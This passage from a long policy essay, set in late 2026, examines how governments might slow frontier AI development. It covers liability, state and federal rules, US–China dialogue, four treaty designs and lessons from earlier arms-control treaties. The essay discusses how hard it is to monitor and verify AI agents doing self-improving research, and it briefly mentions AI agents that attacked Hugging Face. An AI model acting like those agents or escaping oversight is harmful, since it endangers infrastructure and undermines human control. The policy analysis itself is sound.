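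Liability also applies to companies that sign no agreement. Under existing tort law, a developer can owe damages if it fails to take reasonable care and someone is harmed. California's suit against OpenAI, filed three weeks ago, may help show how far courts will hold a company responsible for what its agents do during testing. Amodei wants to keep liability alongside new rules, so that obeying the rules does not by itself protect a company from a lawsuit.

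Courts often look at industry practice when deciding what counts as reasonable care. If most developers kept new models away from AI research for two weeks, a developer that did not would find it harder to defend itself after an accident. A voluntary standard could therefore put some pressure even on companies that reject it. But liability works slowly, and only after harm has happened. Like Tan's penalties, it is also least effective as a threat against the greatest dangers, because no company could pay for a global catastrophe.

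| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on a company that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six signatories, voluntary | None |
| Standards body | Proposed | None, unless a law requires membership |
| White House vetting | No settled system | Can stop a release, as with Fable |
| State laws | In force in California, from January 2027 in New York; no pause required | Apply without its consent |
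| Federal pacing law | Outlines only | Would bind it |
| Liability | Existing law, California suit pending | Makes it pay after harm, if it can |

### Do such rules protect the leaders?

Many critics suspect that Amodei wants rules because they would help Anthropic. Trent calls "frontier" a word that "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that acting on Amodei's fears of doom would conveniently crush competitors. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic is winning the race.

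Some rules would favor large companies. Suppose that risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators cost a developer $20 million a year. That is about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20% of revenue for a start-up that earns $100 million. Anthropic has also asked for a lower compute threshold, which would extend the rules to more small developers. Congress could reduce this advantage by exempting companies whose models are well behind the frontier, or by paying for their evaluations.

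The charge that Amodei only wants to protect Anthropic's position is weaker against the limits on speed. A limit that applied equally to everyone would suit the leader by preserving the current ranking, but Anthropic's own waiting period covers only models that advance the frontier. Under a law written the same way, a company that was behind could use its newest model immediately and catch up. A pause at a fixed capability threshold would also stop the leader first.

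Karpf also objects, but he wants more government control, whereas the Examiner wants less. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that the industry therefore cannot be trusted to restrain itself, and he shares Gyges's view that evaluators lack the government backing that makes bank supervisors effective. He added in September that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Anthropic went public on November 19, eleven days before Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit.

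## Can rival states agree on a plan?

A speed limit from Congress would not bind developers in China. On December 6, six days after asking Congress for a speed limit, Amodei wrote on X that the American industry should not pause alone, but that he would support a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China". The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) quotes him as calling the chances "very low" and adding that "we should try". Two days later, reporters asked China's foreign ministry about this, and its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called for a global framework to keep AI "safe, reliable and under control". In her published remarks, she neither accepted nor rejected a pause.

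Amodei thinks a looser slowdown is more realistic. Democracies would adopt security and export controls that hold China back, and China would limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). These would be two separate slowdowns, not an agreement. The proposal also assumes that China's leaders would hold back while behind, but in the model by Roussel and colleagues, the laggard is the last to stop.

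### Where governments stand

On September 21, 2026, leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on the Finnish president's website. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and let qualified outsiders evaluate their models, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

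The signatories name no threshold, and the institution would convene a meeting rather than order a halt. They include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and the Netherlands. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and India did not sign. Some of these countries share the concern but also want to compete. France convened a Security Council meeting on AI that week, while its president, Emmanuel Macron, said that a global race was under way and that France intended to take part.

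The American government opposes global rules on principle. China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Trump told the General Assembly he rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. The next day, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a new global structure.

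China sounds friendlier to international rules. Xi Jinping told Trump in November that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). But China is behind the United States in AI, so it has more to gain from rules that restrain the leader. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, also warned against technology blocs and urged countries to promote open-source models, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Open models make any limit harder to enforce, because nobody can recall the weights once a developer has published them. Neither government offered in these statements to restrict its own most capable models.

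### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have talked about AI more in 2026 than their public positions suggest. Trump and Xi discussed it at a summit in May. In September the two governments set up a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for all AI, while the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

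On November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said in an interview that they had agreed that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. He also said that American developers had to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

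The incident channel is still vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has said which incidents would justify using it, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that the public statements leave out who would staff it and what would follow an alert. The channel does nothing to slow either country down, but it could prevent a disaster. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might have taken it for an attack by the American government, and a prompt call could have stopped them from retaliating.

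### Four designs

Researchers and campaigners have proposed much more ambitious plans. Most of them fall into four groups:

| Design | What states would do | How they would deal with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Halt, as in MIRI's draft treaty | Ban large training runs and research toward superintelligence | Register chips, inspect sites and, as a last resort, use sabotage or force |
| Limit on self-improvement | Restrict the part AI plays in building its successors | Put evaluators inside developers and track their computing |
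| Single project | Do all frontier development in one shared institution | Work side by side, and search for projects elsewhere |
| Deterrence | Make no agreement, but threaten to disable a rival's project | Spy on it and sabotage it |

### A halt

MIRI's draft agreement centers on the United States and China, with other countries joining them. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and keep it at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s running at a typical 40% of their top speed would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a single unregistered group could do only limited training. People could keep using existing AI products.

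A compute limit alone would become less effective as training became more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, a training run of 10^24 operations could, in a little over four years, produce a model as good as one that takes 10^26 operations today. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify.

That ban is the hardest part of the plan to defend. To enforce it, governments would have to decide which ideas computer scientists may work on, question them about their work and stop them from publishing some of it. Many people in democracies would find this intolerable, and a dictatorship that wanted to cheat could exempt its own scientists from the ban.

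The ban doesn't have to stop every researcher, though. Much of the field's speed comes from well-paid teams that run large experiments and build on each other's results, and a law can stop most of that work. If efficiency then grew by 50% a year instead of tripling, the four years would become more than 11. Governments would have a decade to improve their inspection methods or finish the alignment research.

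MIRI's draft treaty sets no end date for the halt, which would last until development could proceed safely, so in practice it is a ban. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and nothing Trump has said since suggests that this has changed.

### A limit on self-improvement

A narrower agreement would cover only recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) endorses a proposal by the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, that countries press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until researchers have made it safe. AI Safety Connect, which brings diplomats and AI researchers together, also called for limits on it in September. Governments could write Amodei's waiting period into a treaty, or cap the computing power that developers use for research by AI agents.

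This design is closest to what the two governments already say. Xi wants AI to stay under human control, and Bessent wants "human judgment firmly in command". Neither government would have to give up AI products, factory robots or most research. Both also have a selfish reason to sign, because a runaway process would be no use to the government that started it.

The trouble is that inspectors could hardly see a violation, since agents doing AI research look much like agents doing any other programming.

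A waiting period makes this less serious, because each violation gains only a little time. If a new model doubles the speed of research, skipping a 60-day wait gains 30 days. China would have to skip eight waits in a row to make up an eight-month gap, which would give inspectors eight chances to notice. If each new model made research ten times as fast, skipping five waits would be enough, and the violations would come much closer together. So the agreement would be easiest to police if it started before AI agents took over most of the research.

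### A single project

Rival states would not need to race if they developed advanced AI in a single joint project. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, whose members would do this work together, share the benefits and forbid it everywhere else. Chinese and American scientists would work on the same project, so neither country would need inspectors to report on what the other was doing there. Inspectors would still have to look for secret projects outside the consortium.

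The United States proposed something similar for atomic energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled all the dangerous work, from uranium mines to reactors. The Americans offered to give up their bombs once the system was running, but the Soviet Union wanted them to do so first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

A shared AI project would raise the same problem of who gives something up first. American developers would have to show Chinese colleagues their best methods at the start. If the project broke up two years later, the Chinese scientists would go home knowing everything the Americans knew, and the American lead would be gone. Whoever controlled the project would also control the only frontier AI in the world, with no competitor to expose abuses.

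Supporters have partial answers. An AI project could require several governments to approve any use of its most powerful model. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggest modeling the project on Intelsat, which Western countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States began with about 61% of the votes, which made it willing to share the technology, and its allies accepted this in return for access. But the Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival organization in 1971. Weighted votes can persuade an ally to join, but there is little reason to think China would accept 20% or 30% of the votes in a project run from California.

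A joint project limited to safety would be more plausible. The two countries could develop tests, monitors and sandboxes together without revealing how they train their best models. Bessent's planned exchange of testing methods is a very small step in that direction.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think that states can restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that a great power would try to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly on superintelligence, first by spying on the project, then by disrupting training runs with cyberattacks, and, if nothing else worked, by bombing the data centers. In their view, neither side tries for a monopoly because each expects this response. They call the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe that something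 like it already exists.

The threat works only if rivals can see the forbidden step in time. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they could, and the events of 2026 support him. METR's team needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic, with the company's help, to roughly estimate its speed-up, and Anthropic has warned that it might be late to notice a speed-up. A foreign spy agency would have to do better than both, and then persuade a president to attack.

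It would also raise false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a rival starts a forbidden project, and that intelligence agencies notice 80% of such projects but wrongly report one in 10% of the years when there is none. They would raise an alarm in 13.5% of years, and there would be a 77% chance of at least one alarm over ten years. Only about 30% of the alarms would be correct, so an attack would make sense only if stopping a real project prevented more than three times the harm that the attack and the retaliation caused.

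Nuclear deterrence does not depend on such guesses, because a government retaliates after a nuclear attack, when there is no doubt that one has happened. Sabotage has to come before the dangerous system exists, so a government must act on an estimate.

Defenders of the idea can reply that uncertainty can also deter a government considering a secret sprint. That government cannot be sure that spies will miss the project, and the risk of losing a data center worth tens of billions of dollars may be enough to dissuade it. This argument is reasonable if the government expects a modest gain, but much weaker if it expects lasting dominance.

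Sabotage has mostly delayed nuclear programs and driven them into hiding. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq turned to a larger, secret enrichment program, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. AI developers under threat would likewise split up their computing clusters, move them underground and stop publishing figures on their progress, which would make them harder for both inspectors and spies to monitor.

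Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest ways to make the standoff safer. Governments would explain in advance what they would attack and in what order, and companies would build data centers far from cities. The new incident channel might also help, since a government could use it to tell others that an incident was an accident. Even so, sabotage is more convincing as a way to enforce a treaty than as a substitute for one. A treaty would define the forbidden step, and inspectors would supply better evidence than spies. MIRI's draft uses the threat of sabotage for enforcement.

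### What older treaties suggest

Three agreements are worth comparing with a deal on AI:

| Agreement | Could others detect cheating? | What states gave up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Mostly, through inspections and satellites | One class of missile | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles; the treaty ended in 2019 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No, it had no inspectors | Weapons the United States had already renounced | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its program |
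| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Mostly, from samples of the air | Chemicals that industry could replace | States phased out about 99% of the main ozone-destroying chemicals |

The nuclear treaty shows that even bitter rivals can agree to inspections. American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, and Soviet and then Russian inspectors lived outside an American one. The two governments did not have to trust each other, because missiles are large and inspectors could check what left through the factory gates. Chip plants and data centers with 100,000 chips are also large sites with entrances that inspectors could watch.

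Cheating on missiles brought only a small advantage. Hiding ten missiles would not have won the Cold War, so inspectors could miss a few without much harm. If an intelligence explosion is possible, one hidden AI project might give a country a decisive advantage. AI inspectors would therefore have to be better than missile inspectors, and they would start with poorer tools.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a state can agree to a ban and secretly break it. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty, signed it, and then built a secret weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the program was only when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. The same laboratory could make vaccines or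 weapons, so outsiders could not tell from the building which it was making. Research by AI agents is also hard to identify from outside, so a promise to avoid self-improvement would give little assurance without a way to verify it.

People who want an AI treaty often prefer the Montreal Protocol as a model because it worked. It worked partly because the United States stood to gain from controlling ozone-depleting chemicals on its own, an incentive that does not carry over to AI. *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, cites an American government estimate that controls would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if no other country joined. In the worked example, this puts the United States in the top band, where slowing down is the best choice whatever others do. Chemical companies also had substitutes to sell, while nobody has a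 substitute for frontier AI.

The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made joining better than free-riding. An AI treaty could do this even more effectively, because so few companies make advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Scientists could also detect violations of the protocol by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 they noticed that emissions of one banned chemical were rising again, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China, where emissions fell after the government cracked down. The nearest equivalents in AI are monitoring power use and chip sales, which would help detect large clusters but be nearly useless for detecting work on algorithms.

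All this favors limits on large clusters of chips over limits on what researchers and agents may do with them. But the dangerous work increasingly depends on what researchers and agents do with the chips, and less on having large clusters.

An agreement might also take too long to negotiate. The talks on the first treaty to limit nuclear missiles lasted two and a half years, from November 1969 to May 1972. By then the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States, so neither was giving up a clear lead. At the pace of 2026, OpenAI's models will pass through the range that worries Pachocki long before talks of that length could finish.

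### What could the two sides trade?

The United States and China would both be safer if neither lost control of its AI. But if both stopped development on the same day, the United States would keep its lead of about eight months for as long as the halt lasted. China would have little reason to agree to that, except that the lead might otherwise keep growing.

A cap on capability would suit China better. Suppose the two countries set a cap six months beyond the best American model. The Americans would reach it in six months and stop. China, at the same speed, would reach it in 14 months and draw level. American officials would be giving up their lead in exchange for a guarantee that China stops too, and many of them would call that surrender. But a cap is tied more closely to the danger than a date is, and China is far more likely to keep an agreement it does not regard as a trap.

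Chips are the most obvious thing the United States could offer in return for inspections. Bessent says that Nvidia's H200 is still the best chip China can buy with a license, but that Chinese companies have ordered few while they try to build their own. If he is right, offering more H200s would gain the United States little. Access to American chips in overseas data centers may be a stronger offer, since Moonshot expects its releases to slow sharply without it. It is also safer, because the United States could cut off access immediately if China broke the agreement, but could not take back chips already sold. The administration has just restricted that access, and could now offer to restore some of it in data centers where inspectors monitor how the chips are used.

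China could offer inspections at its own data centers and chip plants. It could also agree not to publish the weights of models above the cap, though it would lose some influence abroad. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, mostly in the Global South, and free models are part of its appeal as a partner.

The negotiations are not set up for such an exchange. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* reports that the new US-China trade board deals with "non-sensitive goods" and seems to leave out AI, advanced chips and export controls. The dialogue on AI covers testing and accidents. Officials would have to discuss the two subjects together before either side could trade one for the other.

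The United States and China could reduce the risk of being cheated by trading the American lead for inspections in small steps. If the United States gave up its eight-month lead one month at a time, and China opened a new group of sites to inspectors at each step, a Chinese refusal would never lose the United States much more than one month, rather than all eight. The Baruch Plan failed over which side would move first, and small steps make that question less important, though they also take longer.

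### Could other countries go first?

None of the countries behind the Call for Control has a leading frontier developer, so a pause that bound only them would hardly slow frontier development. They do have customers, though, and Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, wants every country to shut companies that fail basic safety requirements out of its market. Aguirre also wants every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, and to halt recursive self-improvement.

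The threat could be serious for a company. By the earlier estimate, which was on the high side, a one-month pause would cost Anthropic about 12% of its later revenue. If the countries threatening to exclude it supplied more than that, pausing would be cheaper. But each government would have to deny its own businesses the best AI, and Trump could respond with tariffs. Companies could also meet the conditions only for the products they sell in Europe and ignore them in their California laboratories.

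The Netherlands has more leverage, since it is home to ASML and its prime minister signed the Call. If the Dutch refused to sell ASML's lithography machines, everyone's supply of new chips would eventually slow, but the chips that companies already own would not be affected. The Dutch are very unlikely to try this alone, because the machines contain American parts and the Netherlands depends on the United States for its defense.

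Treaties that the main powers don't join have a mixed record. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has not removed any warheads, because no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The United States, Russia and China also stayed out of the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel mines, but so many other countries gave up their mines that trade in them nearly disappeared. Then in 2025 Finland, Estonia and Latvia gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty because they feared Russia. The leaders of these three countries, who all signed the Call for Control, know from experience how hard it is to keep to a treaty that a dangerous neighbor has not joined.

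A coalition could still speed up a later deal between the United States and China. Brakel wants countries to invest in hardware that can verify what chips are doing, which either power might accept more readily from a third country than from its rival. Singapore, for example, could host one of the trusted data centers that inspectors would need for rerunning samples of declared work. Britain leads the G20 next year, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use that role to seek a global system for AI safety, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停*. The United States and China are both members, so Burnham could ask them to start with something neither has refused, such as a common definition of a serious incident and a joint trial of inspections at one data center in each country.
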